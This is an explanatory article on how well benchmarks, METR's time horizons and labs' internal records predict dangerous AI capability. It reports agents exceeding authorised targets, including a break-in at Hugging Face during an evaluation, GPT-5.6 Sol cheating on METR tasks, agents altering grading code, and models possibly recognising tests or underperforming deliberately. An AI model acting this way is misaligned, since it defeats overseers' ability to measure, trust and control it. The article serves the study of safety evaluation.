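# Predicting danger from advanced AI: benchmark scores and the capacity to act in the world

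## What is being predicted, and the kinds of measure

Companies that develop advanced AI systems test them before release for the ability to cause severe harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Governments run such tests too, and the results help determine whether a developer releases a system, to whom, and with what safeguards. Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule that allows systems to be compared. A high score shows that a system has certain knowledge or can solve certain problems under test conditions, but causing harm also takes time, tools, money, access and often other people's cooperation. How well benchmark scores predict danger, and which other measures would predict it better, are open questions.

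In an early framework, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane and colleagues (2023) argued that developers need two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations test for skills such as hacking or strong manipulation, while alignment evaluations test whether a system is inclined to use its skills for harm.

### Severe harm and what it takes

Product safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies that definition to AI. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put figures on severity in its 2023 safety policy. According to the summary in *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, the policy defined a catastrophic risk as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an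 AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The word "directly" is awkward because *ANCHOR* applies the definition to agents that help a malicious user develop a bioweapon, where a person carries out the last steps.

Harm on this scale could come from misuse, where the system helps a person who wants to cause harm, or from a system that acts outside its instructions. The difference matters for measurement because a malicious user brings a goal, money, patience and the ability to act physically, so even a system that only answers questions may add to the danger. A system without such a user has to obtain these things some other way.

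Four terms help to separate the factors involved, and the example of a locksmith illustrates them. A capability is something the locksmith is able to do, such as open most front doors. Propensity is what someone tends to do when there is a choice, and hardly any locksmiths burgle houses. Affordances are the resources and opportunities that allow a capability to have an effect, such as a van, a set of picks and the knowledge that a family is on holiday. Indirect influence is an effect that passes through somebody else, as when a locksmith sells a burglar a drawing of a lock.

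An AI system's affordances might include an email account, a payment card, a connection to a laboratory robot or a person who listens to it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) gives the example of internet access, which lets a model do more, including more harm, so the model needs different and probably stricter tests than it would without that access.

Propensity is harder to measure than capability. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, describes a propensity test that the company built after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The test sets a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. By OpenAI's own figures, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did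 so 0% of the time. A result of 0% does not show that a model never misbehaves. If a system misbehaves in 3% of runs, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 independent runs (0.97 to the power of 100), and a widely used system makes far more than 100 runs. A deeper problem, raised by Barnett and Thiergart (2024) in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, is that a system may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Tests of this kind can therefore reveal a tendency to misbehave but cannot rule one out.

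### Four kinds of evidence

Question benchmarks are the least expensive kind of measure. Anka Reuel's example in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. A program marks the answers, and a developer can repeat the test on every intermediate version of a model during training. The test measures almost none of the skills needed to act on an answer, such as handling equipment, noticing one's own mistakes or getting past a person who says no.

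Agent tasks are closer to real work. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. The software that gives the model those tools, a memory and repeated turns is called its harness. Typical tasks are to repair a program or find a flaw in one. Some researchers grade performance by time horizon, the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Costs rise with the number of steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists about $17,000 to $50,000 for each run of one model through a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Evaluators can run agent tasks before a model is released, once they have a working harness. The tasks usually don't include opponents who respond to the agent, and a pass-or-fail mark doesn't show how the agent worked. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis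 is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, observe that a coding agent gets the same mark whether it fails through a small syntax error or by deleting a whole branch of the code.

In an end-to-end trial, researchers stage a harmful process from start to finish, or as much of it as safety allows. For example, an AI agent can attempt an entire attack on a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and measure uplift, the difference the system makes to their performance. Cyber ranges need specialist engineers, and randomised trials need participants, supervisors and sometimes laboratory space for weeks or months. Researchers run few of these trials, and developers may have moved on to newer models by the time the results arrive. The trials also leave out the final step, because researchers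 may not, for example, release a pathogen to see whether it spreads.

Field data are records of what systems did in real use: incident reports, logs of misuse, and studies of how people use a product. Only field data include real targets, defenders and users. But most arrive only after release, when the harm they record has already happened. They also leave out whatever nobody noticed or reported. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, finds that incident reporting is too thin to show how well current safeguards work. A low number of recorded incidents may also reflect the safeguards in place and the small number of serious attempts, both of which could change.

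### From a score to harm

Simple arithmetic connects the ingredients:

harmful successes = attempts × access × success rate

The number of attempts depends on propensity and on how many people want to misuse the system. Access is the share of attempts that reach a point where they can do damage, and it depends on affordances and on the people who might stop the attempt. Of the three, a capability test estimates the success rate.

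Two hypothetical systems each make 1,000 attempts at some harmful act. System A is much more capable, but a person checks its output and lets through 1 attempt in 100. System B acts directly.

| | Attempts | Access | Success rate | Harmful successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 60% | 6 |
| System B | 1,000 | all | 10% | 100 |

A would score six times as high as B on a benchmark, but B does almost seventeen times as much damage. Raising A's success rate to 100% would add only four successes, but if the person checking grew careless and let through 1 attempt in 10, A's total would rise from 6 to 60.

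This calculation is crude because it treats the factors as independent. A system that is good at persuasion may convince the person checking it to grant access, so the same capability can raise both access and success. The calculation also counts every success equally, though one successful attack on a power grid does more harm than many on private laptops. A full estimate would multiply by severity. Persistence can also make up for a modest score, because at a 10% chance each time, 22 independent attempts on a single target give a 90% chance of at least one success.

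Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a calculation of the same type. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, which look nearly equal. After weighting by real use, this comes to about 1 unrefused request about self-harm and 7 involving hate or toxicity in every 100,000 queries. The calculation does not cover whether anyone acts on the model's answer and succeeds.

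### Validity and the evaluation gap

Whether a test result can stand in for any factor in this chain depends on its validity, a concept from educational and psychological testing. Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers claim it measures. External validity is how well a result holds in other settings, with other users, tools and obstacles. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome.

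Reuel shows how easily one score can be taken to support different claims. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87% on GPQA as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. A reader might conclude that the model reasons like a graduate student, that it can write a research paper, or that it can help with school homework. The first conclusion requires construct validity, meaning that the test measures the reasoning it is meant to measure, and Reuel doubts that multiple-choice questions in three sciences do this. The other two require evidence from those settings, and the score supports the claim about homework much better than the claim about research papers.

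For danger, predictive validity matters most and is hardest to establish. A licensing authority could compare driving-test marks with later accidents, because there are many drivers and many accidents. There is no such record for catastrophes caused by AI, so researchers have to check benchmark scores against something closer to the harm, such as a cyber range, a laboratory task or an incident report, and then argue about how well that evidence predicts a catastrophe.

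*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, covers 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, drawn from the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024 and coded by 29 experts. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so some reported differences between models may be chance. The review is the most thorough available on benchmarks in general, but it covers academic ones, which differ from the tests developers commission for weapons or hacking. The coding also involved judgement,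 and pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample of 46 articles.

Yu and colleagues examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Another 33 search for new instances of risks that researchers already understand, and only two look for risks that nobody had foreseen. Pass-or-fail rates are the main or only result in 79% of the benchmarks. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. In terms of the arithmetic above, most of these benchmarks provide a success rate for known attacks but little information about how bad a success would be.

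Bengio and colleagues report that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, which they call an "evaluation gap". They trace it to three causes. First, many benchmarks do not measure the capability they are meant to measure, sometimes because a model can reach the right option by a shortcut or has met the questions in its training data. Second, even good measurements may not carry over to real use. In one study they cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. Third, no set of tests can cover every way a model might fail. For example, researchers got past some safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense.

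### Why a result is a floor

The evaluation gap can reflect overestimates or underestimates. Bengio and colleagues conclude that tests often overstate how useful a system is, but tests can also understate how dangerous it is. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a test establishes a lower bound on ability. A system that completes a task can do at least that much. If a system fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out, and there is no principled method for telling which.

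In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the buffer overflows in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting flaws in software. A buffer overflow is a flaw in which a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold. Project Naptime then put the same model, without retraining it, into a better harness, where it exploited 71% with one attempt at each flaw and 100% with several.

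The strength of this argument depends on the route to harm. For misuse, testers need only be better than attackers at getting results out of the system. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, especially against amateurs and when testers have versions of the model that attackers cannot obtain, but they think current tests fall short. For a system that acts outside its instructions, outperforming human attackers is not enough, because the system might use abilities that no tester found or deliberately do badly in the test. Failure across several good harnesses, extra training on the task and hundreds of attempts is still better evidence of inability than one failed run, though it is not proof.

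A benchmark score may not even be a lower bound on the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Kirgis and colleagues collect cases in which agents found the answers to hacking exercises on blogs or altered the code that graded them. Such a score is a lower bound only on the agent's ability to pass the test by any means. The collection also includes a scoring bug that lowered one model's result by 16%. Reading the logs of what the agent did is often the only way to tell these cases apart.

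Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games can depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model. In each game the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions, and people can solve all of them. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, which makes the games, published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from a Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The higher score came from a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. The two runs also used different reasoning effort settings, but that explains little of the gap. With both set to "high", the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%, and with reasoning effort set to none they were 35.2% and 96.7%.

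Each score therefore describes GPT-6 Astra together with a harness, an effort setting and a budget. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts how press reports, including TNW's own, immediately caused confusion by comparing the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models, but the higher score is more relevant to judging what a determined user could get out of the model, because such a user will pick the better harness. Neither score measures danger, and ARC Prize itself notes that games with fixed rules and closed goals do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

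### What benchmarks do well

Benchmarks are still useful because they are cheap enough to repeat on every version of a model and give results before anyone outside the company can be harmed. They also measure a narrow thing precisely. With 1,000 independent questions, the margin of error on a score is about three percentage points either way. A randomised trial that measures whether people complete a task, with 50 people in each group, can have a margin of nearly 20 points on the difference between the groups, so it may miss an effect large enough to matter.

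Many benchmarks also track general ability. In a 2024 paper known for the term "safetywashing", Ren and colleagues found that the ranking of models on many safety benchmarks closely followed their general capability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on a reasoning benchmark often agreed with rankings on a knowledge benchmark as closely as with those on another reasoning benchmark. If greater general ability makes most kinds of harm easier, a higher score on almost any good capability test is an early reason to pay for a cyber range or a trial with people. Developers use some tests in roughly this way in their safety frameworks, which are published rules on which test results require which safeguards.

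However, a measure of general ability is a poor guide to any particular danger, and safety benchmarks are not dependable guides either. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model, and a better result on it may mean only that the new model reasons better.

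## How long a task AI systems can finish: METR's time horizon

Most benchmark scores are percentages, and when a score rises from 60% to 70%, it is hard to know how much more work the system can do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, instead uses the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent can finish, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Task length matters for predicting danger because breaking into a company's network or carrying out a research project can take a skilled person days or weeks of connected work.

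### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking the task for faults.

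METR then puts the AI model into a harness and runs the resulting agent on each task six times, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. A program marks each run as a success or a failure. Staff also look for runs the agent passed by cheating and correct those marks.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length:

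P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, whether the increase is from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty.

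For the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8. The exponent then has to equal −ln 4, or about −1.39, which gives:

80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.39/β)

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope β of roughly 0.6 for the tasks in METR's original study. A model with that slope and a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of about 2 hours. If the slope were twice as steep, the 80% horizon would be about 4.5 hours, and with a slope of 0.4 it would be 54 minutes. Models with the same 50% horizon could therefore differ a great deal in reliability.

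Claude Opus 4.5 is a real example of a shallow curve. METR first estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80% success, a ratio of almost eleven, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% figure was about the same as for older models.

The "80%" in an 80% time horizon can mean more than one thing. METR's curve roughly gives the chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length. A forum post, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, contrasts this with the chance of success on a task picked at random from those of the same length. The second measure gives a much shorter 80% horizon because tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty. According to the post, the difference is an order of magnitude.

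A ten-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often read it as the time the agent can work unattended. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's even chance of success at its horizon is an average across tasks. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

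### The series up to Claude Mythos Preview

METR's original study, from March 2025, found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). This increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The figures below come from TH1.1. The first four predate a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%.

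| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | no reliable upper limit |

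Growth appears to have sped up. In the January data, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. However, part of this change came from the choice of tasks. Moving to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut one GPT-4 version's by 57%, which made growth between the two models look faster.

The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR can only find the limit of a model's ability with tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the range of 5 to 66 hours is too wide to show whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real, and quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are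 unreliable with this suite.

The human times are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the other 26. METR (2026) suggested in March that correcting for noise in the task lengths might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The same correction might raise 80% horizons by about 20%.

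The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, tested the trend with METR's data. An error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the attempts on which people failed would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A possible bias that remains untested is that METR may have assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, with an error that grows with difficulty.

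The past trend is well measured, but it is consistent with different forecasts. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits several curves to the horizons and finds that the data do not clearly favour any of them. The average forecast for reaching a one-month horizon is September 2028 if the doubling time stays constant and November 2027 if it shortens.

### How cheating broke a measurement

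In June 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs the model cheated, getting a passing mark without doing the work the task was meant to require. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those runs.

An evaluator can count a cheating run as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. Counting such runs as failures gives the lowest horizon, which may be too low because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving them out changes the mix of tasks, especially if the model cheats more on hard ones. Counting them as successes credits the model with engineering ability it has not shown.

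The highest of the three values is about 24 times the lowest. At the doubling times in the January data, that equals 13 to 20 months of progress, so a decision about scoring matters more here than the difference between several generations of models. Two of the values are also far above 16 hours, the longest time horizon for which METR trusts the suite. None of the three can be used as a measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do.

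The cheating is still evidence about the model's propensities, and it is consistent with OpenAI's propensity test, in which the model often went beyond its authorised target. A time horizon that counts cheating runs as failures does not measure this tendency, although a system that looks for unintended ways to reach a goal may be more dangerous than an equally skilled one that does not.

### The update of November 2026

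METR responded to the lack of hard tasks with a longer suite, Time Horizon 2 (TH2), introduced on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate the doubling time at about 3.6 months (about 110 days), or roughly a tenfold increase each year. This falls between the TH1.1 estimates of 89 days for the trend since 2024 and 131 days for the trend since 2023. The exponential trend therefore did not depend on the old tasks, but the update does not suggest that growth is faster than the fastest earlier estimate.

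The new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Longer tasks make it possible once again to find an upper limit for strong models. But timing several professionals on a task that takes weeks is expensive, and METR already relied on estimates for most of its eight-hour tasks.

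METR also tested models' judgement, and they did worse. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. This works well when a program can check the answer immediately. It is harder to apply to choosing a new research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

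In one of the judgement tasks, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who graded the designs considered none of them useful. Yet Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements can both be true if METR's bar is lower than the standard for a design that its staff would use.

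In another task, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had included a similar test of conceptual reasoning, based on a dataset of rated arguments, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 that September. Errors in such work are harder to notice than a program crash, both for the model and for the people who train it.

These results do not provide a trend comparable to the time horizon. Matt Putz, one of METR's researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations but thought a fuller understanding would need much more work. Graders' opinions replace automatic scoring, so the results depend on who does the grading and what standard they apply.

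An AI agent's weak judgement protects against some kinds of harm more than others. An agent breaking into a computer learns within seconds whether a password works, so it can make up for poor judgement by trial and error. If a plan takes months to show whether it succeeded, the agent has little to learn from.

### Objections to the graph

In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or cause catastrophes. Much of his case starts from METR's own list, in the original study, of ways the tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, which rules out work with no agreed answer. The agent does not cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks penalise a single mistake or require careful use of a limited resource, and the environment usually changes only when the agent acts on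 it.

METR combined such features into a "messiness" score based on 16 factors. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. His objection has weight, but the figure comes from the March 2025 study, in which the best model had a horizon of about an hour, so it doesn't show how models with horizons of 12 hours or more would do. METR accepts the general point. It has found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when reviewers judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

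Witkin also doubts the human times. The original study drew on 286 successful attempts for the 97 tasks in its main collection, or about three per task. METR recruited many of the participants through its staff's professional contacts and paid participants by the hour. Witkin thinks hourly pay gave them a reason to work slowly, although METR also paid bonuses for finishing quickly. As ErnestScribbler's figures show, errors in these times could make a horizon wrong by a factor of two or more, but they would create a false trend only if they varied systematically with task difficulty.

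His concern about memorisation is harder to dismiss for those reasons. He estimates that around a third of the tasks in this collection have solutions publicly available online, and developers may have collected these as training data. If newer models have learned more of these solutions than older ones, memorisation would affect the trend as well as the values.

Critics also question the shape of the curve. *How to game the METR plot* shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long but on none between two and four hours. The logistic curve smoothed out this drop and gave a horizon of 59 minutes, even though the model completed most of the one-to-two-hour tasks. The part of the suite that mattered most for the leading models of 2025 had only 14 tasks, so a few unusual ones could shift the result considerably.

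Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, responded to the result for Claude Mythos Preview in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argues that 50% success is a low bar and that the central weakness of these systems is unreliability. He adds that the suite covers only software tasks, that even a two-day task is short compared with the months-long projects engineers oversee, and that some of the improvement may come from tools and harnesses rather than the models.

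On reliability, METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that one faulty task could distort the result. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. But they would be much shorter. With the average slope of 0.6, the formula gives a 99% horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50% one, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about five minutes. This estimate extends the curve far beyond good data, but it gives a rough idea of how much Marcus's objection could matter.

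METR says that its suite also includes machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and that horizons in other fields have grown exponentially too, from different starting levels. In follow-up work in 2025, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as operating a program by looking at the screen. METR also warns against equating an eight-hour horizon with a professional's working day, because the people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knows the project would often finish sooner.

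Evidence from real work supports reading METR's graph cautiously. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of the graph greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate on the company's own four- to eight-hour research tasks was 35% in October.

### What a long horizon means for danger

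A 50% success rate is too low for an employer who needs dependable work, but it may be high enough for an attacker who can easily try again. Repeated attempts are not fully independent, however. In METR's tests, GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so more attempts would have raised the share it eventually solved to about two thirds at most. An attacker with many possible targets could still look for ones where the agent can succeed.

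Repetition helps much less when a failed attempt alerts a defender, who can close the account or repair the flaw. The relevant figure is then the length of task an agent can finish reliably at the first attempt, which is closer to the 80% or 99% horizon. The right success rate thus depends on the threat model, the step-by-step account of how the harm would come about. This also makes the lack of opponents and of serious consequences for mistakes in METR's tasks a greater limitation for judging danger than the 50% threshold.

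A short horizon does not guarantee safety either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could divide them up. That rule is sensible for measuring difficulty, but a fraud operation could consist of thousands of short, easy conversations. An agent with only a modest horizon could do great damage this way if it had enough accounts and people to contact.

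In the calculation of attempts, access and success, the time horizon mainly helps estimate success in long technical work. It is therefore most relevant to computer attacks and AI research. On AI research, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's uncertain finding that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. The horizon does not measure whether an agent can obtain money or stay connected after somebody notices it, because each run starts afresh in an environment METR provides and stops at a limit METR sets.

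METR has used the horizon as one part of a wider judgement about risk. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from 2025, it estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It concluded that the model was a low-risk step beyond GPT-5 for automated AI research and for rogue replication, in which a system copies itself and keeps running outside human control. METR also considered whether the model's affordances, architecture or training incentives had changed in ways that mattered for risk, and compared the horizon with tasks that people scored by hand.

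The upper end of the range mattered in that argument because a model that probably cannot finish half of the six-hour tasks in a favourable setting is unlikely to manage weeks of independent work against opposition. The TH1.1 suite could not set such a limit for Claude Mythos Preview, so the same reassurance would have had to come from other evidence, such as weak judgement, restricted access or good monitoring.

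## AI agents doing research inside the laboratories

AI companies now use agents to help develop their next models, and some have begun to publish how well this works. Their records show how agents perform on ordinary work, which lacks the clear instructions and automatic scoring of a test. They are also relevant to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI systems, which then speed it up further. If that happens quickly, developers will have less time to check each model before it helps build the next one.

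### OpenAI's records of its own research

In September 2026 OpenAI published success rates for tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents since January. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI graded difficulty by the estimated time a person would have needed. The company counted only tasks with a clear outcome and dropped any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose up to July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

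In an update on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that between March and October, the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work. The figures below come from OpenAI and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an account of the update by the Russian technology site iXBT.

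| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

Broader categories follow a similar pattern. For August to October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. One possible reason is that a summary or an answer only has to satisfy the researcher who reads it, while inference code has to work inside a large system that other people maintain.

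The averages may have risen partly because researchers learned which tasks to give the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI warns of this. Researchers may also give harder tasks to agents they have come to trust, which would bias the averages downward. In addition, the classifier that marks the work may miss mistakes in results that look complete, and these can take people a long time to correct.

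### Comparing these records with benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam compares these records with the time horizons that benchmarks imply. He estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes, based on a similar chart, covering a single period, that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The 80% horizons he derives from benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

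Naam infers those benchmark horizons, which METR did not measure, from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score on this index so that it can compare models that took different tests. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Naam can use this relationship to estimate the horizon of any model with an index score, even one METR has not tested.

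Naam's ratios imply that the rule gives an 80% horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six hours for Google's. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using four hours instead reduces the gaps to 15 times for OpenAI and 27 times for Google. These figures may be too low, because Claude Mythos Preview is older than the agents OpenAI's staff were using in October. Still, more than half of OpenAI's 33-fold gap depends on an extrapolation.

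Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Without this adjustment, the gap between the two sides of the comparison would be wider. He describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, which may explain part of the difference between the two companies.

The choice of 80% success matters too. A rough calculation with the time-horizon formula illustrates this, taking three hours or so as typical of the shorter group of OpenAI's tasks and six of the longer (more exactly, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints). A logistic curve through each month's two success rates gives these horizons:

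| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 h 13 min | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's recent estimates. The 80% horizon hardly changed. Two points are very little to fit a curve to, and the 80% values lie well outside the range those points cover. Still, the slow growth of the 80% horizon fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart. This suggests that agents are getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming dependable on short ones.

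An hour of work may also not mean the same thing in both sets of data. Specialists who know a project are faster than the newcomers METR timed, by a factor of up to ten according to an estimate Naam cites. If OpenAI's estimates assume such a specialist, a task that METR would count as ten hours might count as one hour at OpenAI. Dividing Naam's ratios by ten leaves roughly a threefold gap for OpenAI and a fourfold gap for Google. However, ten is the top of the estimated range, and OpenAI's task lengths are estimates rather than timings of people at work.

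The two sets of tasks also differ in ways that no single factor can correct for. A researcher's request, unlike benchmark instructions, may leave out much of what the researcher wants, and the researcher may interrupt an agent that would eventually have succeeded. Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate how much research work agents can do alone, probably several times over, but 33 is not a reliable measure of the overstatement.

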